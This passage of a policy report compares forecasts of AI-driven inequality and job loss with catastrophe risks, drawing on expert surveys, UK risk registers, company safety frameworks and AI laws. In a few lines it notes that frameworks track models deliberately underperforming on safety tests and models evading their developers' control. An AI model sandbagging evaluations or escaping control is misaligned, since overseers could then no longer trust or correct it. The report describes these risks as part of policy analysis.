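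LEAP panellists answered the same economic questions in February and March 2026. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, the median forecasts across all LEAP experts were 5% growth, 52% participation and 81% of wealth held by the richest tenth. LEAP's economists forecast 55% participation and an 80% wealth share, the same as the economists in Karger's survey. The computer scientists gave the most extreme forecasts, with 50% participation and an 85% wealth share.

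In Karger's survey, superforecasters' median forecast for the richest tenth's share of wealth in 2050 was 74.5% overall and 75.0% in the scenario of rapid AI progress. The people with the best record of prediction thus expect inequality to rise somewhat, but they don't expect rapid progress to add much. Their forecast is one of the better reasons to doubt the 80% figure, although a good record in forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to the distribution of wealth 24 years ahead.

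Disagreement within each group is larger than disagreement between groups. Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in economists' forecasts remained once the scenario was fixed, even when the scenario was highly capable AI. Uncertainty about which scenario will happen accounted for the smaller part. Economists who expected modest effects pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power stations and chip factories take years to build. Those with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to overcome these obstacles.

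All these figures concern the United States. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports LEAP's forecasts on inequality between countries, made in June and July 2026. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, more than twice their recent rate of about 2%. The forecast for developing economies is close to 6%, up from 4.4% in 2025. Developing economies would double in size relative to advanced ones in about 30 years at the recent rates, but would take more than 70 years at the forecast rates. Some panellists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual path out of poverty, in which workers move from farms to factories.

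### Comparing a rare disaster with a gradual shift

Timing is the easiest thing to compare because both sets of forecasts use the same scenarios and nearly the same dates. In these forecasts, a larger proportion of the increase in inequality than of the increase in catastrophe risk arrives by 2030, although inequality has a reputation as the slower harm. Rapid progress adds 6.9 percentage points to the richest tenth's share of wealth by 2050, compared with slow progress, and 3 of those points appear by 2030. For participation, 2.2 of the 4.2 points appear by then. The probability of a catastrophe rises by about 4 points by 2050, with just under 1 of those points appearing by 2030.

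That result calls for some caution. Economists gave slow adoption as a reason to expect modest effects, so it's odd that they expect about half of the fall in participation in the same year that AI acquires the abilities that cause it. They may have assumed that employers would start cutting jobs well before 2030, or they may not have thought much about what would happen between the two dates.

The two harms can also be compared in dollars, though this doesn't settle which is worse. Rapid progress is forecast to add $24 billion to reported cybercrime losses in 2031. It is also forecast to lower workers' share of output by 3 percentage points in 2030, when the economy would produce around $35 trillion a year. About $1 trillion a year would then go to capital instead of labour, roughly forty times the added cybercrime losses. But a fraud victim ends up poorer than before, while workers in the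 rapid scenario earn about as much as they would have in the slow one. The FBI's figure for cybercrime losses also leaves out crimes that nobody reports.

No similar method works for the catastrophe forecasts. A 5% chance of more than 800 million deaths is the probability of an extreme outcome, while the 80% wealth share is the middle of a range of outcomes, so comparing the two percentages directly would be meaningless. That 5% chance implies at least 40 million expected deaths, but there is no agreed number of deaths that equals 7 points of wealth share.

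A fairer comparison would be between extreme outcomes on both sides, and Karger's survey provides some of the data for it. In the rapid scenario for 2050, the median economist gives a one-in-ten chance that labor force participation will be 45.5% or lower. Compared with the slow scenario's 59.2%, that is a loss of about 37 million workers at today's population, more than three times the loss in the median forecast. A loss that large could cause unrest and poverty that the median forecast doesn't reflect. Wealth could also become less concentrated, since the same economists give a one-in-ten chance that the richest tenth's share of wealth will be below 69.9%, less than it is now. The economists were not asked how many people would die or fall into poverty in either case, so even this comparison lacks a common scale for severity.

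The respondents also differ. LEAP's catastrophe forecasts come from policy researchers, computer scientists and economists, while the economic rows of the main table come only from economists. LEAP's own economic medians for the rapid scenario are higher for growth and lower for participation than the economists', so using them would make the economic changes look larger. The catastrophe forecasts are also a few months newer, and the panel's views had been changing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's overall impact by 2040.

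### Wording, samples and the record of forecasters

The most concrete complaint about LEAP concerns how likely the rapid scenario is. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave it a 23% chance. The question had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best description of the world. These can be quite different numbers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The best answer to the question is then:

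0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too. After the complaint, the institute corrected its wording. Karger defended the design because a future vote gives the institute something to score, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. He also said the problem did not greatly affect the report's main results. That seems right for the forecasts in this section, since panellists were told which scenario to assume.

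A critic also argued that the slow scenario was so ambitious that it could have raised people's expectations. Someone who expected AI to stall had no scenario to choose. Later progress has answered this objection, at least for software. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, well beyond the day-long jobs in the slow scenario.

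Karger's team invited 4,866 experts and kept only 121, or 2.5%. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known ones, such as Nobel laureates. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for experience and region made little difference. The close match with LEAP's economists is more reassuring, but both surveys could have attracted people unusually interested in AI.

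Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog posts lose the nuance of its full reports. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, and its complaint was about a LEAP survey on whether AI would beat superforecasters, so it had an interest in the matter. Still, a median of 5% could come from a panel that mostly agrees or from one split between 0.1% and 30%, and these would be very different grounds for policy.

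LEAP is too new to have much of a track record. Its best-known predecessor is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change and tried to persuade each other. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. The superforecasters' track record is therefore not a reason to favor their low estimates of AI risk over the experts' higher ones.

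At least one of LEAP's forecasts now looks too low. In the spring of 2026, the median expert forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Such fast progress is some reason to give the rapid scenario a higher probability than the economists' 14%, and so to take the "rapid" columns more seriously for both kinds of harm, but it doesn't show whether the figures in those columns are right. A forecaster can underestimate how fast AI's abilities will improve and still be correct that employers will take decades to use them, or that a disaster will prompt new rules before it kills hundreds of millions. The tournament's questions about 2030 will help a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says the institute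 will use them to test whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term existential risks.

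## Official risk registers that separate the short term from the long term

Official risk lists include AI alongside floods, wars and pandemics, and two of the best known also consider timing. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), experts rated 33 risks over two years and again over ten. AI ranks near the bottom of the two-year list and near the top of the ten-year list. The British government publishes sudden risks in one document and slow ones in another, and scores only the sudden ones. It scores the risk that covers cyberattacks using AI and puts a department in charge of it, but it publishes no score for AI's effect on jobs.

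### The same risks over two years and ten

The World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that holds an annual meeting in Davos, gets most of its money from large companies. More than 1,300 business leaders, officials, academics and other experts answered its survey in 2025. They scored each risk's severity from 1 to 7, once for the period to 2028 and once for the period to 2036, and the Forum ranked the risks by average score. Each respondent also chose one top risk for 2026.

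| Risk | Rank for 2026 (share choosing it) | Rank by severity, two years | Rank by severity, ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8 (4%) | 30 | 5 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5 (7%) | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber insecurity | 9 (3%) | 6 | 8 |
| Inequality | 10 (3%) | 7 | 7 |
| Societal polarization | 4 (7%) | 3 | 9 |

AI ranks eighth for 2026, thirtieth for 2028 and fifth for 2036. The drop from eighth to thirtieth probably comes from the change of question, as with the two surveys of AI researchers, because respondents are very unlikely to have thought that AI would be dangerous in 2026, nearly harmless by 2028 and dangerous again by 2036. When everyone picks one risk, about 50 people (4% of 1,300) can put AI in the top ten, but they barely change an average.

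The two-year and ten-year lists are based on the same question, so they are easier to compare. AI rises 25 places between them, which the World Economic Forum reports as the largest rise of any risk. The Forum suggests that respondents see AI's harms as still distant, or count them under more immediate risks such as war and misinformation. If the second explanation is right, AI's thirtieth place on the two-year list may understate concern about its near-term harms. A respondent who expects more deepfakes and hacking by 2028 can record that under misinformation or cyber insecurity, which rank second and sixth, while someone who fears that people will lose control of AI systems in the 2030s has no obvious category other than AI. The answers date from 2025, so they may not reflect how respondents see AI now.

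How far a risk moves in the ranking depends partly on how close together the other risks' scores are, so AI's rise of 25 places is a poor measure of how much worse respondents expect its harms to become. Biodiversity loss rises 24 places, from 26th to second, but has the largest increase in severity score.

Inequality stays seventh, but its score probably had to rise for it to keep that place, because respondents expected the vast majority of the 33 risks to become more severe over ten years. They expected only one, economic confrontation between states, to become less severe. The inequality category covers inequality from any cause, including taxes, trade and house prices, and the ranking doesn't show how much of it respondents blamed on AI. Unemployment and lack of economic opportunity form a separate category, which ranks 13th over two years.

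The Forum also maps how the risks are connected, based on which risks respondents think drive others. Inequality is again the most connected risk over the next decade. The Forum says it contributes to other risks as the social contract between citizens and government comes under strain. If that is right, inequality's seventh place may understate its importance, because some of the harm it causes would appear under polarization or conflict. The map is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because it records what respondents believe about causes, and a risk can have many connections without any of them being strong.

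### Who answers the Forum's survey, and what they are rating

The category "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" is too broad to help much in comparing economic and security harms. The Forum's chapter on it covers labour markets, society and global security. A respondent worried about layoffs and one worried about autonomous weapons would both have raised AI's score, and nobody can tell from the score how much each concern contributed.

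The survey also measures perceptions, which follow the news. Economic confrontation rose eight places in the two-year ranking after a year of trade disputes, which is reasonable for a short horizon. But "crime and illicit economic activity" fell 14 places in the ten-year ranking, and it is harder to see what people learned in 2025 that would make crime so much less of a threat in 2036. The World Economic Forum calls the exercise a perception survey and says in the preface that it is not trying to predict the future. That is a fair answer if readers use the ranking as a record of what influential people worry about, but it is less helpful to a finance ministry trying to divide a budget.

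The Forum's funding and membership come largely from business, so its respondents may see risks as executives do. Its published results by type of employer show broad agreement, with every group rating economic confrontation and misinformation as major risks over two years. The groups differed on some lower-ranked risks. For example, government respondents ranked "concentration of strategic resources and technologies", probably the closest category to power concentration, tenth over ten years, compared with 11th overall. Giving business less weight would therefore be unlikely to change the top of the two-year list, but it could change which risks just make the top ten. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because the officials and academics who answered also came through the Forum's networks. The respondents are unlikely to have included call-centre workers, who might lose most from automation.

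### Britain's scored list of sudden risks

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of threats to the country. It now covers only "acute" risks, meaning events that may require an emergency response. "Chronic" risks, which gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life, last appeared in it in 2020 and now have their own document. In the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), officials explain that chronic risks need a separate process and that leaving them out makes the register more useful to emergency planners.

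The latest edition is the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July 2026. It contains 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios. For each one, the responsible department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version once it has set aside highly unlikely extremes. It then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or in the next two years if the risk is a deliberate attack. For impact, officials score seven kinds of harm, such as harm to people, disruption of essential services and economic damage, and combine them into one number. The 2025 edition gives these examples of the scales:

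| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1 to 5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5 to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

In the register, an impact of 5 is "catastrophic". The threshold is 1,000 deaths, compared with a million in the Delphi study, so the same attack could be "catastrophic" in the register but "severe" to the Delphi panel.

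AI-enabled attacks appear in the register as cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes new scenarios for attacks on data centres, water systems and police systems. All three have a likelihood of 5 to 25% and a "moderate" impact score of 3. The 2026 edition also adds the risk of interference in democratic processes, which could involve attacks on election systems or a worsening online information space. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) notes that AI makes cyberattacks faster and more efficient and lets less skilled people carry them out. But officials score each attack as a whole, so a reader can't tell how much of the 5 to 25% is due to AI.

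The two assessment periods also distort the comparison between attacks and accidents, making cyberattacks look less likely than floods or power failures with the same yearly probability. The government sensibly uses two years for attacks because malicious threats can change quickly, but it plots them on the same grid as five-year risks. The common scale therefore doesn't quite allow the "like-for-like comparison" that the government claims. If the yearly chance of an attack stays the same, a probability *p* over two years becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^2.5 over five. The range of 5 to 25% for the new cyberattacks then becomes roughly 12 to 51%, and some of them could move into the highest likelihood band.

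### The slow risks, which have no scores

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025 and still the current edition, covers long-term risks. It lists 26 risks and gives full entries for all except end-to-end encryption, which officials were still reviewing. It has separate entries for AI, cyber threats, fraud, disinformation and the dominance of global technology companies, but none for inequality, even though the minister's foreword partly blames the damage Covid-19 did in Britain on a long failure to address "widespread inequality".

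The AI entry covers AI's effects on labour. Officials write that automation of mental work could disrupt many industries and reduce income tax receipts, and that unequal access to and ownership of AI could worsen global inequality. Jobs in finance and insurance with repetitive tasks are especially exposed. A diagram of connected risks also shows that job displacement could increase inequality, but under an entry on "disproportionate impact on vulnerable persons". That is a rather different subject, because a well-paid accountant who loses half their income to automation adds to the economic harm without being vulnerable in the usual sense.

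The entry also divides AI's harms by time. Officials list AI-generated disinformation and easier access to AI for malicious people under short-term trajectories. Job displacement and a possible arms race appear under "longer-term uncertainties". So even in the document on slow risks, officials expect security and information harms first, though they give no dates or probabilities for this order. The forecasters in the previous section, by contrast, expected about half of the fall in labour-force participation from rapid AI progress to happen by 2030.

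The government doesn't rank the 26 risks or score them for likelihood or impact. Officials argue that probability-based assessment is "less effective" for risks that are systemic and enduring. They are partly right, because pay can fall by 1%, 5% or 20%, and there may be no moment at which anyone could say that the risk has occurred, whereas a flood either happens within five years or doesn't. Officials could still quantify the risk to pay by giving a range for British wages, as the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey did for American labour-force participation.

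The harm left unscored could be large. British employees earn more than £1 trillion a year, so a 1% fall in pay would cost them over £10 billion a year. That would put it at the top level of the register's scale for economic cost, two levels above the new cyberattack scenarios. The 1% is only an illustration, and the register would also combine the cost with six other kinds of harm, some of which might score zero. Still, readers can't tell from the two documents whether the government considers a fall of this size likely.

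The government recommends workshops instead of scores. Participants choose several slow risks, perhaps at random, write short scenarios in which the risks combine, and trace the consequences from one year to twenty years ahead. In the worked example, which combines AI, cyber threats and skills shortages, criminals use AI-designed ransomware and firms can't hire enough people to defend themselves. Such an exercise may help a company notice a weakness it had missed, but it won't show whether to spend extra money on cyber defence or on retraining.

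### Which risks have a worst case and a department in charge

The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) confirms that every risk in the register has a worst-case scenario and a lead department. The lead department must monitor the risk, prepare for it and coordinate the response. Its most senior civil servant answers to a minister, who answers to Parliament. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) assigns departments to 46 types of emergency, from drought to disruption of the armed forces. None of them is AI, job loss or inequality. This is probably not an oversight, because the government defines the list's purpose as covering emergencies.

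The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has some responsibility for AI as a slow risk. In a written answer of February 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that the department keeps a separate AI risk register. It covers national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis did not say how the department scores these risks, or whether it or another department would have to act if AI put many people out of work.

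The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out several possible futures to help officials test their policies, including a bad-case scenario of sorts for AI job losses. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes a future in which AI progress takes off and brings strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". The scenarios run only to 2030, so the government's scientists consider mass displacement plausible within the five years that the register uses for accidents and floods. But the office states that the document is not government policy, so no department has to plan for that future as it would for a national power cut.

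The gap is wider for inequality. It has no entry in either the register or the Chronic Risks Analysis, and no department is responsible for it as a national risk in its own right. The government still addresses it through the taxes the Treasury sets and the benefits the Department for Work and Pensions pays, and officials say that slow risks call for changes in policy more than for emergency plans. But because inequality isn't in the register, nobody has to write down how bad AI-driven inequality could plausibly become, or let outside experts challenge the estimate.

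Slow risks can still influence the register indirectly, because departments must now show at every update how chronic risks, including AI, worsen sudden ones. This works well for security harms, since AI directly changes the likelihood of a cyberattack. The register could reflect job losses only through an event such as public disorder or a strike, both of which were in the 2025 edition. A steady fall in pay that led to no such event would be left out, however large.

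Critics of the British system usually focus on responsibilities that several departments share. The National Audit Office's *Overcoming challenges to managing risks in government* (2023) called for clear accountability for shared risks, and warned that short-term savings in one area can raise costs or risks in another. The report predates the Chronic Risks Analysis, but AI's effects on labour are a good example of the problem. They would reduce the Treasury's tax receipts, raise spending on benefits and increase demand for training, while the science department oversees the technology that causes them. The Cabinet Office's answer is that naming a lead department gives a clear line of accountability, which it does for emergencies.

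Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*, commenting on an earlier edition of the register, suggested that planners should focus more on consequences that many risks share if the number of risk categories kept growing. The government says in its newer documents that it already does this, with national stockpiles and response teams that it can use whatever the cause. Such preparations would help after an AI-enabled attack on a water company but would do little for people whose wages had been falling for ten years.

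The Cabinet Office updates its assessments of sudden risks on a rolling basis. It is also reviewing how it scores them, partly so that it can consider more than one scenario for each, and plans to make changes from 2027. The government has promised a new analysis of slow risks, but its only deadline is the end of the current Parliament, which could be as late as the summer of 2029. By then, its published assessment of AI and jobs could be four years old.

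## Company safety frameworks and laws: which harms count as catastrophic

Britain's register assigns a score and a lead department to sudden harms but not to slow ones. AI companies and the governments that regulate them make a similar distinction when they decide which harms a developer must guard against. In a safety framework, a company states which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The framework has no numbered ranking, but it still ranks harms implicitly, because only harms within its scope can stop a release.

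In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for example, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Critical is the higher of two danger levels in OpenAI's framework, and at that level the company is supposed to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. The framework would not have required OpenAI to do anything if economists had found that Astra would cut clerks' pay by a tenth.

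### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an AI capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
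- **Severe:** a plausible scenario reaches the scale above.
- **Net new:** the same people could not have caused the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

Three capabilities met the criteria in the April 2025 version: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "high" level in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" also needs them during development.

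OpenAI has not published a verdict on each criterion for each harm. Applied to three examples, the wording gives roughly these results:

| Criterion | Cyberattack on power grids | Mass disinformation | Rising inequality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Yes | Only in part | Only in part |
| Severe | Yes | Possibly | Yes, if lost pay counts as damage |
| Net new | Yes, if AI helps weaker attackers | Depends on the description | Depends on the description |
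| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Mostly no | No, while taxes and benefits can offset it |

The cyberattack easily meets the criteria. Testers can measure how far a model gets in attacking a simulated network, and a long power cut across a large country could kill thousands. The attack counts as "net new" even though some governments' hackers could probably have attacked a grid in 2021, because the criterion also covers attacks that AI puts within reach of less capable groups.

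Disinformation is harder to classify. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criterion they failed. Its explanation mentions the definition of severe harm, which is puzzling because a false rumour that put people off a vaccine during an epidemic could kill thousands. A better reason for leaving persuasion out is that its harms are hard to measure. Experiments can show how far a chatbot shifts opinions, but not how many votes or deaths result. Health officials and journalists also usually have time to respond to a false story, though not always enough. OpenAI deals with persuasion in other ways, including investigating influence operations and banning the use of its products for political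 campaigning.

Inequality fails the last criterion most clearly, because it builds up over years and governments can offset much of it. Measurability is nearly as big an obstacle. A test can show that a model handles insurance claims as well as a clerk does. But whether clerks' pay falls depends on how many insurers adopt the model, whether cheaper claims handling attracts more customers, and what other work the clerks can find.

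Inequality could meet OpenAI's severity threshold more easily than it first appears. The definition doesn't require the damage to come from a single event, and it leaves open whether lost pay is "economic damage". If lost pay counts, a 1% cut in American wages and salaries, about $120 billion a year, would add up to more than $200 billion in under two years. But inequality that came only from higher profits might not count, as on the Delphi study's scale.

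Whether a harm meets the "net new" criterion depends on how narrowly someone describes it. Propaganda existed in 2021, but no campaign argued individually with every voter in a country at almost no cost. Inequality also existed, but American workers received more than 45% of output, the economists' median forecast for 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement because AI that speeds up AI research could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences" that people might be unable to reverse. Those consequences would come through several further steps, perhaps over months or years, so OpenAI does not require a harm to be direct or immediate. Whether inequality could qualify therefore depends mainly on whether people could still undo it later.

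Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable risks. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list of "research categories", which it is studying but which don't yet meet the framework's criteria. The five categories include nuclear threats and models that deliberately underperform on safety tests, but none is economic.

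### How Anthropic and Google compare

The other two leading American developers published newer texts in 2026, and neither sets a numerical threshold for harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, describes catastrophic risks as risks of the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind also uses, has levels for "significant" and "severe" harm.

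| Harm | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Has a threshold | Has a threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Has a threshold |
| Manipulation | Not tracked | No threshold | Exploratory threshold |
| Loss of control over AI | Under research | Has a threshold | Has a threshold |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Has a threshold | Has a threshold |
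| Lost jobs, lower wages, inequality | Not tracked | No threshold | No threshold |

Google's treatment of manipulation contrasts with OpenAI's. A model reaches Google's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. Google accepts that this harm would arrive more slowly than others and that society could defend itself. It treats these as reasons against costly security measures, but still includes manipulation in its framework. It recommends the same security level for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks. A company could likewise include slow economic harm in its framework and take lighter precautions against it.

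Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, but the company includes cyber offence in its separate compliance framework for California's law. In its Advanced AI Framework, a June 2026 proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) also asked governments to make large developers test for offensive cyber operations. The voluntary policy alone is therefore a poor guide to how serious Anthropic considers cyberattacks.

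The threshold for automated research comes closest to covering destabilisation. Anthropic worries about AI that dramatically speeds up work in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, where fast progress could upset "the global balance of power". For now, it tests only for the automation of AI research. Robotics is on the list because it could affect relations between states, although it could also cost many warehouse workers their jobs.

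Anthropic must also explain in regular risk reports whether its models' benefits justify the risks it has identified. The policy covers only catastrophic risks and doesn't specify which benefits count. Anthropic could therefore count faster economic growth as a benefit without counting the wages lost in the process as a harm. Anthropic leaves non-catastrophic harms to its usage rules and its research on societal impacts, which don't have thresholds of this kind.

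The similarity between the three lists is weak evidence that they are right, because the companies read each other's work. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework informed its five criteria. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers that had them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks then became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. A harm that the first few companies left out could easily be missing from later frameworks and laws too.

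### California's 50 deaths and Europe's systemic risks

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, has the most precise definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

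- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The largest developers must publish a framework for managing these risks. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, they must also publish reports before releasing powerful new models and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases.

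An attack that killed 200 people could count as catastrophic under California's definition, but it would fall short of OpenAI's threshold of thousands and the Delphi study's threshold of a million. Yet California's definition is narrower in other ways. If a criminal directs an AI system through a hack step by step, the attack doesn't seem to meet the second condition, because a human is supervising the system. Fraud can count as theft, but ordinary scams are too small to reach the threshold. The complaints that the FBI tagged as AI-related in 2025 had average losses of about $40,000 and total losses of less than $1 billion.

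Rising inequality does not meet this definition because it does not come from a single incident, lost wages are not property damage in the usual sense, and replacing clerks is not one of the listed acts. Lowering the damage threshold from $1 billion to $1 million would not change this. Disinformation usually does not qualify either, even if it kills people, because spreading a false story is not a listed act.

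The EU's AI Act starts from a wider definition. It defines systemic risks as those that come from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread widely, with significant effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

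Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code suggests looking at areas such as economic security and concentration of power. A risk is more likely to count as systemic if it is fast or irreversible, but it doesn't have to be either. A developer could therefore decide that mass job loss is a systemic risk and take on duties to assess and reduce it. It would need to link the job losses to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is hard if cheaper models could replace the same workers. It would also be volunteering for work that its competitors might avoid. One framework hosted by METR (2025) repeats the broad definition, including harm to "society at large", but its primary categories are the same four risks.

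The Code led OpenAI to cover manipulation again. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and Europe. Harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped a year earlier, is one of the document's four risk categories. The other three have tiers describing increasingly dangerous models, but manipulation has none, so it does not yet have a threshold that could delay a model's release. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to look for influence operations after release rather than test models beforehand.

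### A proposed trigger for unemployment

Neither SB 53 nor the four specified risks in the European Code include a threshold for unemployment or wages. The nearest equivalent is a company proposal, the Economic Policy Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. It suggests that the United States prepare three tiers of responses, triggered mainly by the unemployment rate.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main responses |
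| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, rules on the pace of displacement |
| 3 | Unprecedented levels | Long-term income replacement, new taxes, wider ownership of AI's gains |

The third tier would involve the least familiar policies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions basic income and sovereign wealth funds as possibilities, but the company says it is less certain about the right answers for this tier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Fortune (2026).

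Unemployment is a poor trigger for a response if the forecasts in Karger's survey are right. With rapid AI progress, the median economist expects only 6% unemployment in 2050, and the median AI expert 8%. Both rates are below the second tier's threshold, even though the economists' forecasts also imply about 11 million fewer people in the labour force than with slow progress. Anthropic also recommends watching participation, wages and labour's share of income, but doesn't specify what levels would trigger a response.

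Most of these duties fall on government, but developers would have to report how customers use their models and how this affects workers, and firms might face rules on how fast they displace staff. Anthropic's companion proposal covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. It would require developers to test their models, pay for outside evaluations and accept that a government agency might block a release. Anthropic chose those four risks because it considers the harm severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term.

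### Should developers answer for economic harm?

One argument for a narrow scope is that developers are better placed to prevent some harms than others. A developer can test whether a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon, then train the model to refuse, monitor its users or restrict access, but it cannot test before release how the model will affect wages. Governments can already respond to economic harm with taxes, unemployment insurance and retraining programmes, whichever company's model caused it. Anthropic also wants to keep its policy focused on the risks it prioritises, and a safety team that had to forecast the labour market would have less time to work on weapons risks.

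But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already measure whether AI can replace their own researchers. OpenAI rates a model's self-improvement capability as high if the model is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One of Anthropic's two tests is whether models could fully substitute for its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Google asks whether AI could do the work of any of its AI research teams at about the same cost. A developer could ask the same question about other workers, such as claims clerks. The answer would not be a wage forecast, but it would give economists and unions information they now have to guess.

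Economic harms are harder to safeguard against than to measure. A model can refuse to help with a nerve agent with little downside, because hardly anyone has a legitimate need for that help. But an insurer that automates its claims desk is using the product as its maker intended. One insurer may ask a model to summarise claims so that it can dismiss half its clerks, and another so that the same clerks can handle more cases. Their requests look identical, so a model that refused the first insurer would also refuse the second.

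Critics of the narrow scope answer that developers make the important choices earlier, when they decide what to build. An article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking distinguishes technology that replaces workers from technology that helps them, such as augmented reality devices that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' findings fit this argument, since the shortfall in young workers' employment is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. But employers share the responsibility, because they can respond to a tool designed to assist clerks by employing fewer of them.

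Competition also limits what one developer can do. Anthropic argues that a firm that slows displacement alone "simply cedes the market" to the rest. That is probably true, but the company makes much the same argument about catastrophic risk in its scaling policy, where it warns that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still makes its own plans for catastrophic risk and calls for industry-wide rules. Competition is therefore a reason to apply a rule to every developer, but it doesn't explain why rules should cover weapons and not wages.

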